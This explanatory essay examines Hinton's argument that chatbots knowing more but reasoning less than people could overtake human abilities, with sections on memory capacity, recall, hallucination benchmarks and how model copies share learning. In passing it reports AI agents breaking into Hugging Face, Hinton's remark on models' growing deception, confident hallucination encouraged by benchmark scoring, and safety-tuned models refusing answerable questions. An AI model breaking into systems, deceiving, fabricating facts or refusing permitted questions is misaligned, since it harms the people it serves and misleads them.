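# Could chatbots that know more than people but reason less well overtake human abilities?

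## The argument and its premises

In May 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began to warn in public that chatbots might soon become more intelligent than people, though as far as he could tell they were not yet. He had worked for some fifty years on neural networks, the kind of software inside every modern chatbot, and this work earned him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, "eclipses a person in the amount of general knowledge it has". He said it reasoned less well than people but could already do simple reasoning, and given the rate of progress he expected it to improve quite fast.

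Until recently, Hinton had thought computer models were inferior to the brain, and he had built them partly to find out how the brain works. He had expected machines smarter than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. In March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less. By 3 May he estimated that machines would become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and added that he could be totally wrong. *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collects these statements. When an interviewer asked why he had left Google, he cited his age and his change of mind, which he attributed partly to GPT-4's performance.

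### What a language model is

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. A neural network simulates many simple, connected units. Each connection has a strength, which is a number called a parameter or weight. Hinton said the biggest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion weights. The weights start out random. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), he explained that the basic problem is how to decide whether a given connection should get stronger or weaker.

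To train a language model, software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could come next. After "Paris is the capital of", an untrained network might give "France" one chance in fifty thousand, the same as any other token. The training program checks which token actually came next in the text. It then uses backpropagation, a technique that Hinton and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s, to work backwards through the network and calculate which small change to each parameter would have made "France" more likely. The program makes all those changes and goes on to the next piece of text. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, repeats this step on very large amounts of text. Shorter stages then train the model to answer questions. To write a reply, the model picks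 a likely token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again.

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, not in a file of facts. Its "knowledge" means the facts and methods it can produce from those parameters without looking anything up. Whatever reasoning GPT-4 could do also came from adjusting its parameters, not from rules that someone wrote down, and people who called it autocomplete took that as a reason to expect very little. Hinton drew the opposite conclusion in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023), arguing that a system has to understand the sentence to predict the next word really accurately.

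### The three premises Hinton stated

His remarks to the BBC come down to three claims about the models of 2023:

1. Language models know more than any person.
2. They reason less well than people do.
3. Their reasoning is improving fast.

Hinton never settled on a figure for how much more chatbots know than people. In May 2023 he said GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human, as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*, and a thousand times as much in a conference talk that Brown summarised in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Neither figure came with a way of counting. Both are best read as "vastly more, across more subjects", which hardly anyone disputes. Part of his explanation for the gap was that many copies of one model can learn separately and pool what they learn.

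Hinton supported the second premise with a riddle he had given GPT-4. Some rooms in a house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should the owner do to have every room white in two years? GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. The answer is odd but it works, and it impressed Hinton because the model had to handle what "fades" means over time. He put its reasoning at an IQ of "like 80 or 90", slightly below the human average of 100. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, thought even this too generous, because he denied that the models could reason flexibly and reliably about unfamiliar things. If Marcus was right, the IQ figure was the wrong measure, since a system could score 85 on familiar kinds of puzzle and close to nothing on unfamiliar ones.

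One riddle can't settle that, so researchers prefer a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every system, to compare this year's model with last year's and with people. Hinton cited no benchmark to the BBC for his third premise, only "the rate of progress". That October, he told CBS News that in five years (2028) a model "may well be able to reason better than us".

### The premises he left unspoken

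Suppose all three claims are true. It follows that models were ahead on one thing, behind on another, and catching up on the second. It doesn't follow that they will overtake anybody. To get there the argument needs three more premises:

4. The improvement will continue for long enough to close the gap.
5. Reasoning is the main thing the models lack.
6. Knowledge and reasoning, put together, add up to general ability.

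Without the fourth premise, models might never catch up with people. For example, people might score 30 points more than the best model on a test, and the model might gain 10 points in the first year. If it keeps gaining 10 points a year, it will catch up in three years. But if each year's gain is half the one before, the gains will be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, which never add up to more than 20, so the model will improve every year without catching up. Nobody could tell from the first year's gain which of these would happen.

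Without the fifth premise, a model could reason as well as people and still fall short at their work because it lacked something else. For example, better reasoning would do little to help a new employee who has read everything and already reasons superbly, but arrives each morning with no memory of the days before.

The sixth premise, that a system with both knowledge and reasoning ability can use them together, is easier to miss. A medical student may know the textbook by heart and be very good at logic puzzles, yet fail at the bedside because the right page doesn't come to mind when the patient describes the symptom in her own words. A model could have the same trouble.

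The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the argument at roughly these two points, in a passage quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to machines. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can only know what someone has learned through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that the argument doesn't need this subtlety. He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the series will at some point pass human intelligence.

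Alexander is right that the ordinary sense works for GPT-3 and GPT-6, since the later model does better at practically everything. But Hinton started in 2023 from the view that GPT-4 knew more than people and reasoned less well, and we can't say which of the two is more intelligent without deciding how much each ability counts. We could say so if models came to lead on every ability people care about, which premises 5 and 6 are meant to establish. Alexander's version also still depends on premise 4, because a series can rise forever and stay below a fixed level, as in the halving example.

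None of this refutes Hinton, who said only that models "soon may be" more intelligent. His argument therefore needs it to be plausible, not certain, that its three unspoken premises are all true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together a chance of about 51%.

### Four meanings of "overtake"

"More intelligent than us" also leaves open who "us" is. To overtake people is to do better than they do at cognitive work, and the claim changes a great deal with the people and the work. A model might overtake:

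- the typical adult at some task;
- the specialist, who does that task for a living;
- the best specialist alive;
- all of these people, at nearly all cognitive work.

Hinton has made claims at every one of these levels, often within the same interview. His IQ figure for GPT-4 placed its reasoning a little below the typical adult's. He told CBS News that AI was already comparable with specialists, in this case radiologists, at understanding medical images. Go and chess programs beat the best players in the world, and he expects that no person will ever beat them again. These are special-purpose programs, not chatbots, and they didn't need to be good at anything else to win. Unlike the other three meanings, the fourth covers a range of tasks as well as people, so it is false if a model still does even one important thing badly. The first three can be true of one task, such as translation,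 without being true of another, such as plumbing estimates.

Hinton made this point himself in an earlier interview, the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*. He thought computers would eventually surpass the brain, but in different abilities at different times, and that it might be very long before a computer understood poetry, jokes or satire as well as people do. On that view, there is no single date of overtaking to forecast, at least under the first three meanings.

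One dispute that tends to get mixed up with this one is about consciousness. Hinton told CBS News that the models of 2023 probably had little self-awareness and in that sense were not conscious, but also that they might reason better than people in five years. He saw no conflict between these claims, and there is none, because a mathematician can mark an exam without knowing whether its author felt anything. By 2026 he was calling AI systems "beings", and Marcus answered that language-model researchers were making interactive fiction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, suggests that much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right. That may be true for questions about how to treat such systems or what they might want, but it doesn't affect whether they can solve more problems than people.

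The other dispute is over whether machines will dominate people simply because they are smarter. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejected that idea in an interview that Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* quotes. One can accept every premise above and still agree with LeCun. AI can also do serious harm before it overtakes people at most things. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and Hinton compared the episode to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Portfolio's *Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól* (2026) reports his warning that something on the scale of Chernobyl could follow this year or next, though he does not regard catastrophe as preordained. One of his examples is a week-long failure of the financial system, which would not require a machine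 that surpasses people at unrelated tasks such as writing novels.

### How Hinton has restated the argument

In December 2025 CNN asked Hinton whether he was more or less worried than when he left Google. He said he was probably more worried, because AI had "progressed even faster than I thought", particularly in reasoning and deception. He added that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months, as Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*. So by his account the third premise had held up better than he expected, and the second was becoming outdated.

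Hinton (2025) also stated the fourth premise explicitly in *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution*, an essay for *Time* that month. He wrote that networks work better as they get bigger and see more data, and that the money going into scaling them up "will ensure that they continue to improve", with help from the breakthroughs one can expect in a young technology. "Ensure" is much stronger than anything he told the BBC. He wrote that large systems now knew "thousands of times" as much as any one person. He rated their creativity as similar to the average person's and still far below Newton's or Shakespeare's, which makes creativity a third ability beside knowledge and reasoning. He also wrote that most experts expect AI to be much smarter than humans at almost everything within 20 years, but he named no survey. That prediction uses "overtake" in its fourth and most demanding sense.

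By the end of May 2026, Hinton had become more specific. He spoke at the Sana AI Summit in New York on a day when he was delighted by the news that an AI had proved a statement of the mathematician Paul Erdős. He predicted that AI would surpass the world's best mathematicians within a decade. He thinks mathematics suits machines because a program can make its own conjectures and test them, and that language models could learn in a similar way from inconsistencies in what they already believe. He expected matching Einstein to take longer, perhaps 20 years. These claims are about the best specialists, and the first covers a single field. But Lichtenberg also quotes him as doubting that there is "anything about us that the AIs won't get in the end". Hinton therefore no longer needs premise 5 in its original form, because if reasoning turns out to be only one of several missing abilities, he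 expects AI to gain the others too. This makes his position harder to refute with a counterexample, but it also weakens the support for "soon", since each further ability may take additional time to arrive.

In October 2026, President Trump wanted AI renamed "superintelligence". Hinton told the *Guardian* that the word already had a clear meaning, "smarter than people", and that nobody could make AI smarter than people by calling it so, as reported by Common Dreams. In an account of the same interview by the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」 辛頓：證明他對AI幾乎一無所知*, the term means surpassing the whole of human intelligence in every respect. A system could meet the first definition decades before the second. Hinton also defended the odds he gives for human extinction, saying they expressed a serious risk, though critics had taken them as a prediction. Those odds concern control of AI, so someone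 can reject them without taking a position on whether AI will overtake human abilities.

Later that month Hinton met Pinker on a panel about truth at the Starmus festival in Tenerife. ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports that Pinker agreed with Hinton that people had underestimated language models. Hinton said that AI would come to understand things people never will, just as rats will never understand prime numbers, and that if a far superior AI says something is true, "you'd better believe it". But Pinker insisted that the usefulness of such systems depends on whether their answers are correct and can be checked. Answers are easier to check in some fields than in others. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, even one that no person could have found. People can check a diagnosis by waiting to see what happens to the patient. Where people can neither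 follow the reasoning nor test the result, they could not tell an AI that had overtaken the best specialists from one that was confidently wrong.

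## What it means for a model to know more than any person

Pinker's worry about checking answers applies even to the claim, which hardly anyone disputes, that language models know more than any person. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) recounts how the researcher Bojie Li and a few peers have spent three years asking each new model what it knows about Hackergame, a yearly hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o knew that the contest existed but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, several models could list challenges from consecutive years.

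Did GPT-4o know about Hackergame? That depends on which of four things "know" means:

- storage: the information is somewhere in the parameters, whether or not any question brings it out;
- recall: the model produces the fact in answer to some question;
- reliable recall: the model produces the fact however someone words the question;
- knowledge of its limits: the model declines to answer when it doesn't have the fact.

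GPT-4o recalled that there was such a contest but did not detect where its knowledge stopped. Its reply did not show whether the real titles were missing from its parameters or stored there but not retrieved.

### How much a person and a model can store

Storage is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one birth date out of 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits, because halving the list sixteen times leaves about one date.

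Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how many bits of experience an adult retains. Merkle (1988) explains the main method in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and short passages of music. They were tested minutes or days later, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. Landauer allowed for what people could score without having seen the material, and divided the remainder by the time the volunteers had spent on it. The result was close to two bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime, that is somewhat more than 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

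Merkle thought this estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. Landauer also worked from the number of words that Stanford students knew, and Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, report that all his estimates were of the same order of magnitude. They estimate that an average adult has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the English language, nearly all of it word meanings. That is about 1% of Landauer's total, so most of what a person remembers must be something other than vocabulary and grammar.

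In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much knowledge language models can store by training them on invented facts, which could be counted. They made up as many as 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer, and trained models from scratch on nothing but short biographies of these people. Those five facts come to about 47 bits per person. From a model's accuracy on them, they calculated the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Models of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared a thousand times in training. At that rate a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

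In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings instead of facts. Each string was 64 randomly chosen tokens, containing 704 bits of information. A random string has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. As the researchers added strings, the amount that a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

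Hinton put the biggest chatbots of 2023 at about a trillion parameters. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, the sum is:

10¹² parameters × 2 bits per parameter = 2 × 10¹² bits

2 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per person = 2,000

At 3.6 bits per parameter, the ratio is 3,600. Both numbers are close to Hinton's guesses, which ranged from hundreds to thousands of times as much as a person knows.

However, the factor of 2,000 compares what a person has actually remembered with the most a model could contain. Landauer estimated what people retain from ordinary life, not what a brain could hold if someone drilled it with random facts for decades. He made this distinction in the title of his 1988 reply to a critic, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The figures for models are capacities. The nearest equivalent for the brain comes from counting synapses, the connections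 between neurons, and allowing a few bits for each. Such estimates start at around 10¹³ bits, at which the person could hold five times as much as the model. Merkle distrusts them because the brain is highly redundant and many synapses may add nothing to memory.

Ordinary training also falls well short of Allen-Zhu and Li's conditions. When each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, storage fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was also junk, storage fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate, the trillion-parameter model would hold only 50 times as much as a person. Putting a source label such as "wikipedia.org" in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, because the models learned which sources to memorize. Real training text is a mixture of these cases.

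The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter counts memorised noise rather than knowledge, and Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters, a fifty-thousandth of the size in question. A similar experiment with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only 0.78 bits per parameter, so the figure depends a good deal on what the model is trained to store.

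None of these numbers is a count of the facts a model knows. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model can store about one two-thousandth of the text. Morris and colleagues found that once a model is full, it retains less of particular passages and more of the general patterns. Some of its capacity therefore goes to grammar, arithmetic and so on. This saves space, since a model that can multiply has no need to store the value of 2¹⁰⁰ as a separate fact. But it also means that we can't work out how many facts a model knows from its capacity, and have to ask it questions instead.

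### What models can recall

Li's main test measures recall with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, all about facts that no one could work out, such as the year in which a little-known museum opened. Across 93 models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameter count raised accuracy by roughly the same number of points. Newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, although small models became much better at reasoning over the same years. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, but if the result holds up, developers have to add parameters to improve recall, while they can improve reasoning without adding any.

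Models' recall also has limits. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the subfield and one real paper, system, co-author or employer of a computer scientist whose work had only 10 to 50 citations, though her students could. Li adds that some models score too low because they refuse to answer questions they could have got right. In heavily safety-tuned models, these refusals can hide tens of percentage points of recall.

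Two exams come closer to what people usually mean by wide knowledge. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing averages 25%. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts who could search the web scored 34%. These scores are probably for the larger GPQA collection, whose hardest questions make up the Diamond set. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model had beaten PhD-level experts on the Diamond questions. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed the exam among its legacy evaluations.

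The non-experts' score is the most informative of these numbers, because they could look up any fact on the web and still got two-thirds of the questions wrong. So the questions must require more than facts. A model that does well on them has shown both knowledge and reasoning, but we can't tell from its score how much each contributed.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-vetted questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, also mixes reasoning with knowledge. A refined version, HLE-Diamond, separates them into 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. A human baseline for the whole exam would be hard to interpret, because anyone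 who took it would be an expert in a few of its subjects and a layperson in the rest.

The two best models still lack a good deal of specialist knowledge, since they miss between 42% and 50% of these questions. The knowledge half may be harder for people as well as for models, so the gap doesn't show that models now reason better than they know. That would be the reverse of the models of 2023, which Hinton described as strong on knowledge and weak on reasoning.

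### What happens when a model doesn't know

When a model lacks a fact, it often supplies a false one in the same confident tone as the true ones. Researchers call this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three answered, but none gave the right title or year.

Kalai and colleagues argue that training would lead to such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true. Take a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday. A model trained on thousands of biographies learns that a date comes after the words "was born on". If the training text hardly ever included a particular person's birthday, the model still predicts a date, because biographies almost never continue with an admission of ignorance, but one date is about as likely as another.

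Later stages of training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but mostly they haven't. Kalai and colleagues blame the way researchers score models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who tune their models to do well on these tests teach them to guess.

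Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a test for Artificial Analysis that takes away this incentive. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, each hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. The model has no search tools, and its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" counts as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then:

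accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to get right, not among all its answers. If a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and has a hallucination rate of 50%, it gives only five wrong answers. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A model that has probability q of being right gains q − (1 − q) points on average by answering, so it should answer only when q is above one half.

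At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 reached 57%, a record at the time, but its hallucination rate was 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026, and its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the newest scores. In the table below, "≈" marks figures calculated from the published ones with the formulas above.

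| Model | Date of result | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | ≈49 | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | ≈49% | ≈31 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | ≈37 | ≈20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Oct 2026 | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Oct 2026 | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5 | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 recalls more facts than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives wrong answers about four times as often. Which model knows more depends on whether a wrong answer does any harm. Fable would be the better choice for a pub quiz, but Carbon would be better for checking drug doses.

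A low hallucination rate proves little by itself, because a model could get a rate of zero by never answering. The lowest rate among the newest results is 4%, for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. But accuracy and net score have both risen quickly. The best early net score was 13, for Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By October 2026 the best was 54. Easier questions can't explain the rise, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower as a result.

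Hallucination tests ask each question in one form, but a model may recall a fact when asked about it in one direction and not in the other. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a made-up person composed a made-up piece of music. When then asked who composed the piece, the models could not answer. The researchers called this the reversal curse and found the same pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

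The failure occurs when a model has to recall a fact from its parameters. Models can reverse "A is B" when it appears in the prompt. In 2024 Olga Golovneva and colleagues partly remedied the failure by training models on each text both forwards and in reverse, which made them far better at reversed questions. A model that writes out its thinking could in principle get round the problem by listing celebrities and recalling each one's mother. People have some of the same trouble, as most who can recite the alphabet would struggle to recite it backwards. The reversal curse shows that one correct answer is weak evidence of reliable recall, but not that models know nothing.

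Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more hardware than it needs for what it stores. On the estimates above, it has about 10,000 times as much. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored knowledge much more densely, with 2 bits in each 8-bit parameter. If Landauer's idea applied to models, such dense storage would make retrieval clumsy. Allen-Zhu and Li's results give some reason to doubt this, since their models could still answer direct questions about the invented people, such as when one of them was born.

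### The library objection

A library also holds more information than any person remembers, and nobody expects libraries to overtake people. If knowing is just storing information, this objection succeeds, because a warehouse full of hard disks would then also know more than any person.

But a library doesn't answer questions. A reader has to use her own knowledge to work out which book to fetch, understand it, and combine it with what other books contain. The GPQA baselines give some idea of how much that work matters. The skilled non-experts had the web, which is larger than any library, and scored nine points above blind guessing. A model that beats the experts has contributed both reasoning and knowledge that access to a library doesn't provide. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to understand the terms and abbreviations in a question before it can search efficiently for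 the answer, which is also true of people.

A better version of the objection is that a book's errors are the same for every reader, who can see who wrote a passage and check it. A model that answers from its parameters can make new errors for each reader, and it can't show where a claim came from. Web search restores only part of the book's advantage. The benchmark HalluHard consists of 950 three-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the source still did not support the model's claim. Anthropic has released several stronger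 models since then, so the current rates may well be lower.

A library is therefore better for checking answers, but Hinton's first premise requires only that models be better at producing them, which they are. The premise is true if knowing means answering questions correctly from memory across very many fields. No person could answer 68% of expert-level questions on 42 topics that way. The premise is false if it means that models know everything people know, or that they know more than each specialist about her own subject. For example, the computer scientist with 30 citations has colleagues who can describe her work when the largest models cannot.

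## Why digital networks can hold and share so much knowledge

In May 2023, the month he spoke to the BBC, Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge. Its abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, gives two reasons why the models know more than people. Many copies of one network can train on different data and share what they learn. Digital computers can also use backpropagation, which "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware", which brains resemble. He concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His reasons support the claim about knowledge much better than the claim about intelligence.

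### How copies pool what they learn

Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and the process repeats four steps:

1. Every group of chips starts with an identical copy of the network.
2. Each copy reads a different piece of text and computes a small correction to every one of its weights.
3. The copies exchange their corrections and average them, weight by weight.
4. Every copy adds the average to its own weights, so that all the copies are identical again.

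Suppose one weight is 0.500 in three copies of a network. The copy that reads a chemistry textbook computes a correction of +0.004, the one that reads a court judgment −0.001, and the one that reads a recipe +0.003. The average is +0.002, so all three copies change the weight to 0.502. A single copy would have made the same change if it had read all three texts before adjusting anything. So, not counting the time they spend exchanging numbers, a thousand copies can do in an hour what would take one copy about six weeks.

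People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. The millionth weight does the same job in every copy of a model, but a synapse in one person's brain has no exact counterpart in anyone else's. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and her student has to adjust his own connections until he can say and do similar things. Hinton puts the content of a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits. In a podcast interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits". That makes one exchange worth ten billion sentences:

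10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10¹⁰ sentences

*Does Biological Intelligence Have Any Advantages Over Digital Intelligence?* gives a rate of 39 to 60 bits per second for human communication. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for 530 to 810 years to communicate a trillion bits.

However, a trillion bits of corrections can't contain more information about the world than the text they came from. Suppose 1,000 copies each read 4,000 tokens between exchanges. If the model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each token takes at most 16 bits to specify, so the copies have read at most 64 million bits in total. One exchange therefore passes on at most as much as 640,000 sentences, rather than ten billion. Pooling the corrections takes far more traffic than sending every copy the text, but it saves each copy from having to read all of it.

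Even so, 640,000 sentences is an enormous amount to take in during the few seconds such a step might last. In the abstract of his *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton says that averaging makes copies "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. That is much closer to the right figure than a factor of ten billion.

### Deployed copies don't pool anything

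Hinton put the point more strongly in the conference talk that Brown summarised: "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it." This is misleading even about training. If only one copy in a thousand is trained on a fact, averaging shrinks the resulting correction to a thousandth of its size. Allen-Zhu and Li had to show their models each invented fact about a thousand times before the models stored such facts at the full rate. A fact that appears in one document will therefore hardly change any of the copies, including the one trained on that document.

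It is more misleading about the chatbots people use. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), a Korean critique, says that today's chatbots don't learn in real time. Developers do nearly all the training before they release a new version, and the weights then stay fixed, so even if a million users correct the same mistake in one afternoon, no copy's weights change. A chatbot seems to learn from its user because software saves earlier messages and adds them to the model's input. Whether future systems can keep learning after release is an open problem. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to solve it, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

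OhmyNews also doubts that copies in different data centres could pool their learning at all, because one copy's training might raise a weight that another's lowers, and because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. These objections are weaker. Opposite corrections are normal in training, as with the textbook and the court judgment above, and developers deal with them by averaging. Rounding differences don't build up if all the copies return to the same weights after every exchange. Merging would be harder if the copies first learned separately for months, because by then the same weight might serve different functions in different copies.

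Once a model is trained, its developer can run it on another ten thousand machines, and each copy starts with everything the original learned. People can't copy what they know this way, so a medical school has to teach every student from the beginning.

### Mortal computation

Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that can't be copied to other hardware. He introduced it in his 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, which *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) quotes. A digital chip uses a good deal of energy to keep every 0 and 1 exact, so that the same weights do the same thing on any chip. Analog hardware, which computes directly with physical quantities such as voltages, needs much less energy, but no two devices behave in quite the same way. A network that learns on an analog device comes to depend on that device's quirks, so its weights "are only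 useful for that specific hardware instance" and its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. Digital knowledge is "immortal" in the sense that anyone who has kept the weights can run them on a new machine.

An old analog machine could still pass its knowledge to a new one that learned to imitate its outputs. But people teach each other in the same way, and Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls education "a slow and painful process".

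Hinton invented the term "mortal computation" while trying to make this kind of computation work. Backpropagation needs an exact description of what each part of the network did, which an analog device can't supply. The Forward-Forward algorithm doesn't need that description. The network receives real and fake examples, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fake ones. Hinton found that learning rules of this kind did well in small networks but fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew. Early in 2023, he abandoned his decades-old belief that making artificial networks more like brains would improve them.

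Other researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same idea. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require inseparable hardware and software. The best argument for this is that the brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large model takes megawatts. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) agrees that hardware has to exploit its own physics to become much more efficient, and that a network trained on it would then be mortal. It also says that many brain-inspired learning rules don't necessarily match backpropagation on digital hardware. Both sides could be right, because energy efficiency and easy copying are different advantages. Hinton's argument depends only on easy copying, as long as someone is willing to pay for the electricity.

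### Is backpropagation better than the brain's learning rule?

A very small network is enough to show how backpropagation works. It has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input is 2 and the weight on the first connection is 0.5, so the hidden unit has the value 1. The weight on the second connection is 3, so the output is 3. If the right answer was 4, the output has to rise, and backpropagation works out how much each weight could contribute, beginning at the output:

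- Each unit added to the second weight raises the output by 1, the value of the hidden unit.
- Each unit added to the hidden value raises the output by 3, the second weight.
- Each unit added to the first weight raises the hidden value by 2, the input, and so raises the output by 2 × 3 = 6.

The first weight has six times as much effect as the second, so its correction is six times as large. In a network with a hundred layers, the calculation carries these products back from layer to layer, and a single backward sweep gives the correction for every weight. Nudging one weight at a time and rerunning the network to see whether the answer improves would take a trillion runs to correct a trillion weights once.

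Hinton bases his case for backpropagation on how much chatbots know relative to their size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, roughly a hundred times as many as the biggest chatbots of 2023, yet he thought GPT-4 knew far more than a person. If it knew a thousand times as much, it held 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain does. In a *60 Minutes* interview that Digital Scholarship quotes, he said this suggests that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

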